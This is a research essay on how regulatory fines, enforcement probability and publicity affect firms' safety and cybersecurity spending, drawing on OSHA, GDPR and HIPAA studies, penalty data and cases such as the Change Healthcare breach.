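Johnson (2020) calculates in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming* that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. An earlier draft put the figure at 40 or more. The estimate clearly depends on the method of calculation, but even the lower figure is a large effect for a one-page document.

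This is strong evidence of general deterrence, in which punishing one firm changes how other firms behave. The size of the fine can't explain the effect, because penalties were nearly the same on both sides of the cutoff. Johnson doubts that the press releases worked by making inspections seem more likely, partly because the neighbours improved at least as much on rules that the press release had not mentioned. They also improved only in areas where unions were strong. He concludes that employers feared how their workers would respond to bad publicity, such as by demanding safer conditions or leaving. If he is right, the study supports the moderate reading, in which fines are only one of the losses that influence a firm.

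The effect may be smaller for famous companies. A poultry plant in a small town seldom makes the news, so one press release about it can change what nearby firms fear. A company that journalists already watch closely may learn less from a competitor's bad publicity.

### How companies set security budgets

Computer security is a good place to look for firms that calculate expected losses, because the Gordon–Loeb model gives them a formula. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security at large organisations. Only a few used a numerical measure such as return on investment to set priorities, though a minority, mostly in finance, had to present their budget requests in those terms.

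Firms much more often followed industry best practice or a framework, a structured set of controls and procedures that a company can compare with its own, such as the well-known one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Moore and colleagues don't give an overall count of framework users, but of 22 firms whose executives thought they were spending too little or about the right amount, 18 had a framework. When the executives ranked the reasons for their spending, they most often chose perceived risk reduction and compliance.

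One retailer's security chief reckoned that exposing the firm's tens of thousands of credit-card records could lead to a $2 million fine as well as cleanup costs. But he thought this kind of calculation made no sense for other decisions, such as where to use encryption. Another executive refused to tell his board there was a 20 percent chance of a $20 million breach within five years, because he didn't think the argument would persuade them.

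News of breaches at other firms seems to have had more influence. Eighty-eight percent of the executives said their budget had grown, and most attributed management's support to recent breaches in the news, such as the one at the health insurer Anthem. Five said they lacked support from senior management. Their firms had not had a recent security problem and saw no need to do more than regulations required, which is roughly how every firm would behave if the strong reading were true.

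The sample was small, and IBM, which sells security services, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. Newer interviews had similar results, however. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) reports on 2021 interviews with 18 board members, executives, security chiefs and consultants at some of the largest UK-based organisations. Most interviewees said setting the budget was the only security decision boards took part in. Seven mentioned "risk appetite", the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, but none explained how a board would decide on it. Boards also liked to see how their company compared with its competitors. In a survey by the security company Thycotic, reported in Security Magazine, 46 percent of security chiefs compared their buying decisions with those of other companies in their sector.

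Some companies do calculate the losses they might face. A security chief interviewed in Help Net Security's *To get funding, CISOs are mastering the language of money* shows the board a loss exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that losses will exceed any given amount. This practice may become more common, but one interview isn't enough to tell how common it is now.

Fines can still influence a company that never calculates an expected penalty. Two of the security chiefs whom Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed said regulation helped them get funding. The researchers also suspect that boards focus on the loss of personal data, and neglect other security problems, because they fear being fined for it. In such a company, having an enforceable duty may matter far more than the exact size of the fine. A change to a popular framework could then affect more budgets than doubling the maximum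 fine. But when companies copy each other, a whole industry can underspend. Sixty-four percent of the executives in the study by Moore and colleagues thought their peers were spending too little.

### Certainty, severity and a law without cases

*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports a test of Becker's rule with managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act. Researchers gave them hypothetical scenarios and found that the managers were equally sensitive to the size and the likelihood of the fine, as the rule predicts for risk-neutral firms. But the scenarios stated both numbers, which managers have to guess in practice.

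Evidence from actual enforcement suggests that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Cohen showing that US Coast Guard inspections reduced spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. The managers Gunningham and colleagues interviewed were also influenced far more by years of steady inspection and enforcement than by any single penalty, whether against their own firm or another. This makes sense if managers notice an inspector's visits but rarely look up the size of fines.

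But inspections may deter violations only if they sometimes lead to a fine. Johnson cites a study by Shimshack and Ward in which EPA inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections that ended without one had no detectable effect.

When a law with high maximum fines is new, companies know how severe a penalty could be but have no cases to show how likely one is. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, whose maximum fines depend on turnover, are at this stage. A high maximum can still attract attention. Opdenbusch and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 companies by Klein and colleagues, who found that the introduction of the GDPR helped to put cybersecurity on boards' agendas. But attention doesn't always lead to spending, and without cases, companies can do little more than guess what penalty to expect. Many will probably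 look to industry standards and their competitors, so the first official guidance may affect budgets before any fine does.

The first fines could then considerably change what companies expect. Announcing a huge fine and then cutting it by 80 or 90 percent could reassure them, much as the small daycare fine seems to have reassured the parents in Haifa. A regulator with few investigators would probably do better to impose several substantial fines that it can defend against the companies' lawyers than to announce one near the maximum.

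## European data-protection fines and security spending

Unlike the EU's new AI rules, the GDPR has led to thousands of fines since it took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to secure the personal data they hold, and it covers foreign companies that handle data about people in the EU. Its introduction let researchers study whether the threat of much larger fines makes companies spend more on security.

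### The rule and the fines so far

For the most serious violations, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is twice its annual turnover.

The law firm CMS keeps a widely used database of published fines. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) lists 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion as of 1 March 2026. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) by DLA Piper, another law firm, reports a total of €7.1 billion as of January. Most of the difference probably comes from a €746 million fine against Amazon. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) notes that a Luxembourg court set this fine aside in March 2026.

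The average fine in the CMS database is about €2.3 million, but few companies pay close to that. The ten largest fines add up to €4.2 billion, or 69 percent of the total, and Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp account for €2.7 billion of this. The other 2,675 fines average about €710,000, and some regulators publish fines of only a few hundred euros.

Failure to secure data is the third most common reason for a fine, but it accounts for little of the money. Only two of the ten largest fines concern security, both against Meta and worth €516 million together. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, analyzed the CMS data in *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026). It put fines for security failures in 2025 at just over €40 million, or about 3.5 percent of the total of nearly €1.15 billion. The largest fines mostly punish companies for using personal data, or sending it abroad,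 without a valid legal basis, which better security would not have prevented.

The expected fine for a reported security breach in Europe is small, roughly €250. That is the €40 million in security fines divided by about 160,000 breach notifications, based on DLA Piper's average of 443 a day in the year to January 2026. Some of the fines concern older breaches, and CMS believes that many fines never become public, so the true figure could be several times higher. A large technology company also faces a much greater risk than the average firm. But even €2,500 per breach, ten times that estimate, would not pay for much security.

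Fines are especially rare in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts the British total since 2018 at £65 million. The reduced fines for British Airways and Marriott make up more than half of that.

### Security jobs in Britain

The most detailed evidence that stricter data-protection law increases security spending comes from Britain. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2022) examines whether companies sought more security staff after two changes to the ICO's powers.

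The researchers first used the regulator's activity logs to find out which industries it had dealt with most. Between 2012 and mid-2018, the ICO took action in 5,783 cases against 1,819 businesses. In an average year, about five cases ended in a fine, three in an enforcement notice (an order to start or stop doing something), eleven in an improvement plan, and about 800 in advice or a single corrective step. The researchers counted the businesses affected in each of 143 narrowly defined industries and classified the top quarter as highly exposed to enforcement. Many of these industries were in finance and property, and few were in manufacturing.

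Until 2015, the ICO had to prove substantial damage or distress before it could fine a company for breaking the rules on electronic marketing, which cover nuisance calls and unwanted emails. An amendment that year made fines easier to impose by removing that requirement, but left the maximum at £500,000. In May 2018, the law that implemented the GDPR in Britain raised the maximum to £17.5 million or 4 percent of turnover.

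To measure spending, Koutroumpis and colleagues used a database that covers nearly all British online job adverts, between six and nine million a year. They calculated the share that asked for at least one of 87 security skills. They then compared highly exposed industries with other industries in the same commuting area, before and after each change in the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the share would have moved in parallel in the two groups if the law had stayed the same. It did so until 2015.

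After the first change, the share of adverts that asked for security skills rose by 0.26 percentage points more in the highly exposed industries than in the others, an increase of 26 percent on the 2015 average. After the second change, the increase was 52 percent. In a separate analysis of about 4,000 named firms, the increases were 37 and 73 percent.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other definitions of exposure and with service industries alone. The table gives the extra increase in highly exposed industries, in percentage points.

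| How the researchers compared industries | After the 2015 change | After the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms the ICO acted against | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| The same, service industries only | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Number of ICO cases | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Number of ICO cases, with rare and severe actions counting for more | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The last row is the study's closest test of whether strict or soft enforcement matters more. It gives fines and enforcement notices more weight than advice, and the estimated effect is slightly larger. This suggests that industries with experience of strict enforcement reacted more strongly, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers did not estimate the effects of fines and advice separately, so advice alone might have caused much of the increase.

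The effect of the 2018 law was about twice as large, although the ICO imposed fewer fines and enforcement notices after it than in the years before. At face value, a higher maximum fine had more effect than frequent fines, which contradicts the evidence from Coast Guard inspections and environmental enforcement. But the same law also required companies to report data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours. The ICO also announced its original proposed fines for British Airways and Marriott during this period, and companies did not learn that they had been reduced until late 2020.

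The pandemic may explain some of the increase too. In the national figures, the share of security jobs in highly exposed industries rose from 1.31 percent in 2018 to 1.42 percent in 2019 and 1.74 percent in 2020. About three-quarters of the rise came in 2020, when many offices sent their staff home. The method removes shocks that affected all industries in an area equally, but remote work probably created more security problems for banks and estate agents than for factories. The effect of the 2018 law is smaller but remains when the researchers leave out manufacturing.

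The result for 2015 is puzzling because a higher risk of fines for nuisance calls gives a company little reason to hire a network-security specialist. Companies may instead have been preparing for the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, two years before it took effect. That explanation fits the comparison of commuting areas, where the highly exposed industries did not pull clearly ahead until 2017. If it is right, the 26 percent increase is weak evidence of what making fines more likely does.

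The increase came almost entirely from firms that relied heavily on data, which the researchers identified from the digital skills in their earlier job adverts. Other firms showed no significant change. Firms with large cash reserves in 2015 doubled their response after the 2018 law, while the response of firms with little cash stayed flat. A bigger threatened fine may therefore have little effect on a company that can't afford to hire anyone. Koutroumpis and colleagues also found that, after the legal changes, the rate at which new firms entered the highly exposed industries fell by up to 1.4 percentage points from an average of 12 percent, and the rate at which existing firms closed rose by up to 0.9 points from an average of 7 percent.

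A job advert shows that a company wants to spend money on security staff, but not that the company's data became safer. The 87 skills include malware analysis, cryptography, data privacy, information governance and knowledge of ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Someone with the last three might prevent breaches or might mostly write documents for auditors. The study therefore measures a mixture of safety and compliance spending.

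### Fewer breaches or fewer reports?

*Regulating Data*, a study of 1,013 US firms by Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto, compared firms that had to follow the GDPR because they handled data about people in the EU with firms that didn't have to. According to a summary by the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, the firms covered by the GDPR invested more in data protection after it took effect. They also reported about ten fewer breaches a year, which the researchers estimate meant up to 34 million fewer leaked records.

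The law was costly for these companies. Their market value fell by 0.6 to 1.1 percent, or $42 billion to $76 billion, in the week the GDPR became enforceable. Their sales later grew 5.8 to 6.6 percentage points more slowly than the comparison group's. By contrast, the researchers estimate that dealing with the additional breaches would have cost companies $205 million to $561 million a year. This estimate doesn't capture the full benefit because it excludes harm to the people whose data would have leaked.

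Motoki describes the finding as firms becoming less likely to *report* a breach. A company that hides a breach looks the same in the data as one that never had one. The GDPR may also have given companies more reason to hide breaches. In a sample of 62 breaches, the researchers found that the share prices of companies with stricter data-protection duties fell by up to 5.3 percent in the five days around the announcement, relative to companies outside the regulation. Other researchers have argued that companies may profit most by disclosing small attacks and hiding large ones.

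There are also reasons to think that some of the improvement was real. The GDPR strengthened the duty to report breaches, so reports should have risen if security had stayed the same. The decline seems to be in breaches caused by hacking and malware, which security spending can prevent. But a company may also fail to notice hacking, or may hope that outsiders never discover it.

The comparison group is another difficulty. Motoki and Pinto chose healthcare, banking and insurance firms because strict US data laws already applied to them. If criminals began to attack hospitals more often after 2018, other companies would appear to have improved even if their security had not changed. The study is reasonable evidence that breaches fell somewhat, but ten breaches a year is a small number, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better security, less reporting and changes in what criminals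 attack.

Reports can also rise for reasons unrelated to security budgets. DLA Piper counted 443 notifications a day in Europe, 22 percent more than in the previous year. The firm isn't sure why, but suggests that international tensions led to more attacks and that newer laws made companies more aware of their duty to report.

### Share prices after a breach and after a fine

The fall of up to 5.3 percent after a breach could be much larger than any possible fine. If a company's shares are worth twice its annual turnover (an invented ratio), a 5.3 percent fall in its market value equals 10.6 percent of turnover, while the GDPR's maximum fine is 4 percent. Motoki and Pinto suggest that investors expect litigation costs connected with fines. Investors may also expect the company to lose customers.

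*The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, examines how share prices respond when a regulator announces a fine. It covers 25 announcements from 2019 involving listed companies, most of them European. For each company, it uses the previous 120 trading days to estimate how the shares normally moved with the market, then compares the price predicted from that pattern with the actual price after the announcement.

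After four trading days, counting the day of the announcement, share prices were on average almost 1 percent below the prediction, and they were below it in 19 of the 25 cases. The average fine was about 0.15 percent of the company's previous-year revenue, and the largest was just over 1 percent. In almost all cases, the fall in market value was much greater than the fine.

The average loss was €1.2 billion, but it would be less than half that without Google's parent company, Alphabet, which lost €19 billion in market value after a fine of €50 million. The market value of a company that large often changes by billions of euros within a week, so other news could easily have caused the fall. The researchers also tried ten different periods around the announcements and concentrated on the one with the largest fall, which makes the 1 percent figure look more certain than it is.

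By the tenth day after the announcement, share prices were on average back to their predicted level. Estimates are less precise over longer periods, so a small lasting loss is still possible. But a fall that lasts a week costs a company very little unless it has to sell new shares during that week. It would add almost nothing to the company's own losses that a security chief might cite to justify a larger budget.

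Investors may react more strongly to a breach than to a fine because they learn about the breach first. By the time the regulator announces a fine, often years later, investors have probably already allowed for one. The two studies use different companies and periods, so they can't confirm this. If it is true, companies have more reason to fear news of a breach than news of a fine.

### The reasons firms give

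In a survey by the European cybersecurity agency, 70 percent of respondents named regulatory compliance as a driver of their security investment. No other answer exceeded 42 percent, although the options included customers' requirements, past incidents, damage prevention and requests from the board. These results seems to support a large role for the law, but they provide little evidence about the GDPR in particular. The question's examples of regulation were NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, which are newer EU laws on cybersecurity.

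Philippou and colleagues found that the typical organisation spent 9 percent of its information-technology budget on security, about the same share as a year earlier. Median security spending was €1.5 million. More of the money seems to have gone to technology and outside suppliers, and less to the organisations' own security teams. Regulation may therefore have changed what organisations bought more than how much they spent. However, a survey can't show what they would have spent without regulation, and they might have cut spending.

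Banks, by contrast, ranked compliance about the same as other reasons, even though they face some of the strictest security rules. Philippou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that regulation has become part of the banks' daily work. If so, the share of managers who name compliance could fall while the law still determines much of what they do. The agency helps carry out EU cybersecurity policy and has an interest in finding that the policy works, yet it reports that 30 percent of organisations, and 63 percent of small and medium-sized ones, had not tested or assessed their security in the previous year.

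The GDPR may have prompted more French companies to update their security protocols, but only for a time. In 2015, 14.2 percent of companies with at least ten employees had updated their protocols in the past year. The figure rose to 18.3 percent in 2019 but was only 12.1 percent in 2022. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, cites these numbers as evidence that the GDPR reduced underinvestment in security. The numbers are at least as consistent with companies preparing once for the GDPR, though a company that wrote good protocols in 2018 may not have needed new ones four years later.

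### Separating fines from the rest of the law

The GDPR both raised fines and required companies to report breaches and, in serious cases, to tell the people affected. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) estimates that this notification duty alone prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. The estimate can help measure what the law achieved, but the calculation does not include fines.

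The CNIL started with a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries, which recorded how much money and time they had lost to four kinds of identity theft. It combined this with an estimate that 8 percent of people in the EU become victims. To estimate how many thefts notification had prevented, it used two earlier studies of breach-notification laws, which found that such laws reduced identity theft by 2.5 percent and 6.1 percent. Applying these percentages to European losses gives €405 million to €988 million in direct savings.

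The rest of the estimate consists of online sales that businesses would have lost because victims became more cautious. In a German study, people made fewer online purchases after someone stole their credit-card details, which cost businesses about €2 a week per victim. The study followed them for only 18 weeks. The CNIL found no research on how quickly the effect fades, so it assumed a decline of either 0.5 or 1 percent a week. This assumption affects almost a third of the final figure.

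The CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in showing that the law produces benefits, but it calls its estimate preliminary and mainly illustrative. The estimate leaves out other possible benefits, such as those from encryption, so the true total could be higher. However, no one measured a fall in European identity theft after the GDPR. If European companies or customers respond to notification differently from those in the earlier studies, the estimate could be much too high or much too low.

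In the same publication, the CNIL uses the Gordon–Loeb model to estimate how much companies underinvest. In its example, a company that would lose €400,000 from a breach spends €60,000 on security. The best budget for society is about €75,000 if other people would lose a further €80,000, and €177,000 if they would lose €800,000. On this basis, the CNIL considers a shortfall of 20 to 66 percent likely. The range comes from assumptions about harm to others, not from data on what companies spend, so it illustrates the normative reading without testing it.

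A better way to separate the effects would be to look at places that introduced notification without large fines. California did so years before the GDPR, and Ford and colleagues cite research by Murciano-Goroff which found that companies' web-server software there became at most 2.8 percent newer. That is much less than the 52 percent rise in demand for security skills in Britain, but the difference is only a weak hint that fines matter a lot, because updating server software and hiring staff are very different measures.

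A regulator that learns of more breaches can punish more of them, and CMS observes that breaches increasingly lead regulators to examine a company's security as a whole. The duty to notify therefore raises the expected penalty as well as the risk of losing customers. Motoki suggests that more specialised oversight by directors may explain why US firms invested more, but the directors may have paid attention to security because they feared a fine.

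Compensation claims add to a company's private loss. According to DLA Piper, the English Court of Appeal ruled in 2025 that claims for distress under data-protection law need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, which could encourage group lawsuits. But Ireland's Supreme Court indicated that people who claim only for distress should expect very modest awards.

The European evidence makes it likely that the GDPR increased security spending, at least for a few years and among firms that hold a lot of data, but it does not show that fines caused most of the increase. Average security fines have been so small that a firm that predicted them accurately and had nothing else to lose would hardly have changed its budget. The strong reading can explain the hiring in Britain only if companies greatly overestimated their expected fines, which is possible while a law is new. The moderate reading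 does not need this assumption, because it allows for the cost of public breaches, lawsuits and lost customers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could provide some new evidence. Companies would have to notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The maximum fine would stay the same. If security spending then fell, that would suggest the maximum fine alone is not enough to sustain it. But regulators would also hear about fewer breaches, so the chance of a fine might fall too, and researchers would again have trouble separating the effect of the reporting duty from the effect of expected fines.

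## US health-privacy penalties: small, capped and rare

US health-privacy law caps fines at a dollar amount that is the same for a village clinic and a national insurer, whereas the GDPR ties its maximum fine to a company's turnover. The US regulator also rarely collects a fine. Hospitals have worked under this law for more than twenty years, and their record shows what organisations do about security when they have little reason to fear a fine.

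### The duties and the caps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. The office's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance for 2024 sets out the main duties. The Security Rule, in force for most organisations since April 2005, requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic patient records. Since 2009, organisations have also had to tell patients and the government when they lose unsecured data.

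Some safeguards, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a hospital must adopt them if they are reasonable and appropriate. If one isn't, the hospital must document why and use an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable.

The penalty depends on how blameworthy the organisation was. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) gives a minimum penalty for each violation and a $2,190,294 cap on what an organisation can owe for breaking the same requirement in one calendar year. On paper, the cap is the same for all four levels of blame.

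In practice, HHS applies lower caps to three of them. It announced this policy in its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019), after its lawyers reread a 2009 statute and concluded that the caps should be $25,000, $100,000, $250,000 and $1.5 million. According to *HHS Raises HIPAA Violation Penalties Effective January 28, 2026*, by the software company Prospyr, the policy still applies, and inflation has raised the lowest cap to $36,505.50. I adjusted the next two caps for the same inflation to get the other approximate figures in the last column.

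| Level of blame | Minimum per violation | Yearly cap on paper | Yearly cap in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the violation | $145 | $2,190,294 | about $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $2,190,294 | about $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $2,190,294 | about $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

An organisation that breaks several requirements over several years can owe several times the yearly cap.

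### A stolen laptop in Dallas

In its *Notice of Final Determination* (2017), the HHS Office for Civil Rights ordered Children's Medical Center of Dallas to pay $3,217,000. Consultants had advised the hospital in 2007 and 2008 to encrypt its portable devices, but it let staff keep using unencrypted ones until 2013. A BlackBerry with data on about 3,800 people disappeared at an airport in 2009, and a doctor lost an iPod with data on 22 patients in 2010. In April 2013 someone, probably a cleaner, stole a laptop with the records of 2,462 patients from an operating-room storage area.

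The office put the violations in the "reasonable cause" tier. The hospital argued that nobody was known to have suffered harm, so the office charged the minimum, then $1,000 per violation. It counted each patient whose records were exposed as one violation. The penalty for the laptop would have been $2,462,000, but the cap at the time reduced it to $1.5 million, 39 percent less. The iPod added $22,000. For the missing safeguards, the office counted each day as a violation and charged another $1,695,000. It went back only six years, so it charged nothing for the loss of the BlackBerry, which had exposed the most people.

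The penalty reached its cap at 1,500 patients, and any beyond that added nothing. Under the lower caps that HHS now applies, penalties in this tier reach the cap at about 100 patients, so a hospital that exposes a million records owes no more for the exposure than one that exposes a hundred.

The 2019 policy would also have reduced the rest of the penalty. With a cap of $100,000 per requirement per year, Children's would have paid $807,000 for the same violations, a quarter of what it actually paid.

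Children's did not request a hearing within 90 days, so it lost its right to appeal. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston appealed a $4.3 million fine from the office. It had lost an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted USB drives with data on about 35,000 patients. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole penalty. The court held that MD Anderson met the encryption rule by having a mechanism for encrypting data, even if some devices were left unencrypted. It also held that a hospital "discloses" records only when it actively releases them to an outsider, which a victim of theft does not do. HHS had spared other organisations after similar losses, and it had applied a $1.5 million cap where the statute allowed $100,000. The government had already conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000.

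The same court covers Dallas, so the charge for exposed records, which made up nearly half of the Children's penalty, would probably fail there today. Like British Airways and Marriott, a hospital with good lawyers should expect to pay much less than the regulator first proposes.

### The chance of paying

Most organisations had to follow the privacy rules from April 2003, but HHS collected nothing for the first five years. The first payment came in July 2008, when the hospital group Providence Health & Services settled for $100,000, and the first formal penalty followed in 2011. Annual totals later rose to $23.5 million in 2016 and almost $29 million in 2018, according to JD Supra (2019). The 2018 total included the MD Anderson penalty.

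In 2024 the HHS Office for Civil Rights closed 797 compliance reviews, all but 12 of which had started with a breach report. Thirteen of the 797 reviews, or about one in 61, ended in a payment. The payments averaged $674,000, so the expected payment per review was about $11,000. In 2022, only three of 846 completed reviews ended in a payment, according to The Salus Group. The office also resolved 28,228 patients' complaints in 2024, and nine of them led to a payment.

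Figures for 2025 suggest a slightly higher risk. HIPAA Guide's *Four Healthcare Orgs Fined for Risk Analysis Failures* reports 751 large breaches, those affecting at least 500 people. Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* counts 18 settlements and penalties that year, the largest $3 million. Even if all of these followed large breaches, the chance that a large breach led to a settlement or penalty was about one in 42. The office then announced no settlements for six months, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*. In April 2026 it announced four on one day, totaling just over $1.1 million (Physicians Practice (2026)).

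These ratios are rough because cases take years to settle. Three of the 2024 ransomware settlements concerned attacks in 2017. There may have been fewer breaches then, which would make the true chance of paying a penalty somewhat higher. But the delay also reduces the penalty's cost to the hospital, by about half over seven years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

A hospital also faces these penalties only if it has a large breach. In the data of Angst and colleagues, there was roughly one breach a year for every fifty hospitals. At that rate, the expected penalty is about $220 per hospital per year. The rate is more than a decade old, but even if a hospital now had a large breach every five years, the expected penalty would be only $2,200 a year. Settlements usually also require a corrective plan, which the office monitors for one to three years and which can be costly for a small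 practice.

HIPAA allows penalties for breaking its rules even when no one is harmed, but in practice enforcement mostly follows harm. Of the 730 reviews the Office for Civil Rights opened in 2024, 665 followed a breach report, and it carried out no audits because it lacked the money. A hospital with weak security and no breach so far therefore faces almost no risk of a penalty, which removes the main advantage of penalizing conduct rather than harm.

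The payments also have little connection with the number of people affected. Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota paid $500,000 after ransomware affected 10,229 people, or $49 per person. Providence Medical Institute in California paid $240,000 after attacks that affected 85,000, or less than $3 per person. The office also considers how badly an organisation broke the rules, so the amounts need not match. But a security chief could hardly use them to predict a fine.

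In January 2025 HHS published a draft of a stricter Security Rule that would require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), protection against malware and plans for responding to attacks. HHS had expected to finish the rule in May 2026, but now projects July 2027 and lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Such dates can change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The new duties would give the office more violations to penalize, but without more investigators they would do little to raise the chance of a penalty.

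### Encryption and the safe harbour

Many US states passed breach-notification laws in the 2000s. Most included a safe harbour under which an organisation that lost encrypted data did not have to notify anyone. This gave hospitals a reason, unrelated to fines, to buy encryption. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used the laws to examine what hospitals bought and whether it prevented data losses.

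The study followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining an annual survey of hospital technology with a list of publicised breaches that volunteers had collected from news reports and government records. In states with a full safe harbour, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it. In states whose laws had no full safe harbour, the share rose from 50 to 54 percent. Some states had a safe harbour but exempted hospitals from the notification law, so the safe harbour gave hospitals no reason to encrypt. The share in those states rose from 47 to 54 percent, a smaller increase than where the safe harbour covered hospitals, which supports the view that the safe harbour itself changed hospitals' behaviour.

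Encryption did not reduce publicised losses. In an average year, 1.9 percent of hospitals had one. After allowing for hospitals' size, finances and other technology, Miller and Tucker found that those with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised loss. But hospitals with more to lose may also be more likely to encrypt, so the researchers used the safe-harbour laws to isolate encryption adopted for legal reasons, and estimated an increase of 1.5 points.

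Carelessness could explain this. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop containing data on 28,400 patients from a nurse's car near Detroit. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff take less care of a laptop they think is safe, and that managers who buy encryption may neglect controls on who can open the files. In their first estimate, the extra losses came from missing equipment and fraud by insiders, while theft did not increase. In their second, only the link with fraud was statistically clear.

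The study can't show whether the safe harbour drew money away from better precautions, because it has no data on staff training or on most other security measures. Hospitals may have spent just as much on those as before but gained a false sense of security. Miller and Tucker also counted publicised losses, not the harm they caused, and a thief can do little with an encrypted laptop without the password. Encryption could therefore have made losses more common and still reduced the total harm. Only eight of the breaches involved hackers, so we can learn little from the results about hacking, which is today's main threat.

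The study gives good evidence that hospitals responded to a specific legal reward by buying the product that qualified for it. This fits Cooter's account of sanctions. HHS has a similar arrangement nationally. Properly encrypted data do not count as "unsecured," so losing them does not trigger the duty to notify.

### Acting early and choosing suppliers

The reason for a security investment may affect how well it works. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, whose hospital study favoured investing before a breach, found that early investment had less effect when it came with regulatory pressure. They concluded that hospitals gain more from precautions they choose themselves, perhaps because they look for their own weaknesses instead of working through someone else's list. Alternatively, the hospitals under the most pressure may have had weaker security to begin with.

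Hospitals also seem to neglect the choice of software, one of their most important security decisions. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, matched hospitals' technology purchases with the breaches reported to HHS. When choosing an electronic records supplier, hospitals mostly followed their purchasing group or the local market leader. They responded little when a product's vulnerabilities became public, although hospitals that used a vulnerable product suffered more breaches. After a breach, hospitals bought more security technology but did not change their records supplier.

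Replacing a records system is expensive and disruptive, so it may be sensible for a hospital to keep a flawed one. But that choice also affects other hospitals. Marti found that a hospital faced a higher risk when other large providers used the same supplier. A criminal who finds a way into a popular product can use it against every customer, so each new customer gives criminals more reason to look for one. A penalty based on one hospital's own safeguards does not cover this externality. Marti argues that minimum security standards and insurance cannot solve the problem alone, and suggests using competition law to make the market less concentrated.

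### Change Healthcare

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that processes a large share of US medical claims. They used stolen login details to enter a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack exposed the data of about 192 million people, according to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*. Many hospitals and doctors could not bill insurers for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and said the attack cost it a total of about $3.1 billion in 2024.

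The highest yearly cap, $2,190,294, comes to about one cent for each person affected. HHS could fine the company more if it found several violations. In an extreme hypothetical case, where HHS found that the company had wilfully neglected ten requirements for six years, the maximum would be $131 million. That is 68 cents per person and about 4 percent of what the attack cost UnitedHealth without any fine.

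Some limit is necessary, because without one even the minimum penalty for reasonable cause, $1,461 per patient, would add up to $280 billion. But a fixed dollar cap has the least effect on the companies that can do the most damage. UnitedHealth's other potential losses should have given it a far stronger reason to act than any fine, yet it left the system without a basic precaution. Its managers may not have known about the gap, or may have thought an attack unlikely.

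### Why hospitals spend anyway

In Miller and Tucker's data, 57 percent of hospitals used encryption in 2008, the year HHS collected its first payment. If the strong reading were true and hospitals knew their expected penalties, they would have spent almost nothing on protecting patient data. Some may have greatly overestimated the risk of a fine, but the response to the safe harbour suggests hospitals also wanted to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying patients.

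A breach is expensive even without a fine. Marti cites an IBM estimate that a breach costs a healthcare organisation about $10 million on average, roughly 900 times the expected payment of $11,000 per review. IBM has an interest in a high figure, and the average depends heavily on the largest cases, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the fine would be small by comparison. Lost customers probably explain less of the cost than in other industries. Marti also cites a study by Kwon and Johnson in which breaches had no immediate effect on patients' choice of hospital, since many patients have few hospitals to choose from.

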